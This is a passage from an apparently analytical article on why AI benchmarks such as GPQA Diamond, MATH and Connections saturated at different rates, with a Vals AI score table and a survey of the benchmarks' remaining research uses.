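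The quality of the questions may well have helped, but it doesn't explain why models neared the maximum score on Connections, which nobody designed to be hard for machines, at almost the same time as on MATH. A more likely reason is that a solver can often find its own mistakes in both. A wrong group leaves words that don't fit anywhere, and a wrong value for *x* fails when the solver puts it back into the equation. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice these mistakes.

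A false belief about how a compound reacts offers no such warning. The rest of the solution can be perfectly consistent with it. That would explain why majority voting hardly helped o1 on GPQA, and why the test held out until models knew more or recalled it better. Vals AI's results for models with their reasoning modes off (or without one) show this second kind of progress, because the amount of text per question barely changes:

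| Model | Tokens per question | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,760 | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,760 | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,860 | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,960 | 79.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o while writing only slightly more. It also beat o1, which scored 73.2% in the same table with 5,010 tokens per question. The table can't show how much of the gain comes from knowledge, because later models have also had more training in reasoning and may make better use of a short reply.

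On Extended Connections, by contrast, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off scored barely higher than the much older GPT-4o, although Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 60 even without reasoning. Scores on the extended puzzle also took about a year longer to get near the maximum than scores on the original. Since a solver can no longer find the hardest group by elimination, it has to think of the phrase or name that connects the words. Checking helps it reject a wrong group but doesn't help it find that connection.

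All three kinds of difficulty held back useful work less than some people had assumed. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, admits he expected a model that could answer even half of GPQA's questions to have much larger effects on the economy. Burnham replies that a high score was only ever evidence that a model would succeed on similar questions, meaning self-contained, graduate-level science problems, and that people were wrong to expect more from it.

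### What the sets are still good for

A test that can't rank the best models can still rank weaker ones. Scores in Vals AI's table range from 27.0% to 95.5%, and 68 of the 138 models score below 80%. Many of those are old, but companies still build small models, and a developer choosing one can learn something from the gap between Qwen 3.8 27B (88.9%) and gpt-oss-20b (68.9%).

When most models do well on a test, a score close to what guessing would produce is a useful sign that something is wrong with the setup. Laguna M.1 is last in the table at 27.0%, although it used 17,660 tokens per question, while Laguna XS.2, from the same family, scored 55.1%. Vals AI's marking program searches for a phrase such as "answer is" followed by a letter in brackets, so Laguna M.1 may have had trouble with the format or with finishing its replies.

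Liquid AI's Pipette uses GPQA Diamond to compare compressed versions of the same model, which store its parameters with less precision so that they can run on smaller computers. Each version answers every question five times, for 990 replies in total. The repeats make sense because a small loss from compression could easily be hidden by the variation between single runs.

GPQA still serves as a comparison for new benchmarks. *The Metanym Game* ran GPQA Diamond on the same twelve models as its own test, two weeks after generating the new test's material, so that GPQA's questions could not have influenced it. Researchers also still use GPQA and MATH-500 to measure how training methods affect small models, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics and science. Errors in the answer key do little harm here if they affect the model's scores before and after training in the same way. Contamination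 is a greater danger, as shown by the gains on MATH-500 after training with random rewards.

In some studies it makes no difference whether the answer key is right. Young's experiment with hints on the Diamond questions depended only on whether the model's answer changed and what the model wrote about it in its chain of thought. Zollicoffer and colleagues used the same questions to test methods for detecting wrong answers from a model's reasoning. A faulty key matters in that test because it labels good reasoning as bad. The best models are also of little use for it, since seven wrong answers out of 198 leave almost nothing to detect. Researchers therefore have to take the reasoning from a weaker model.
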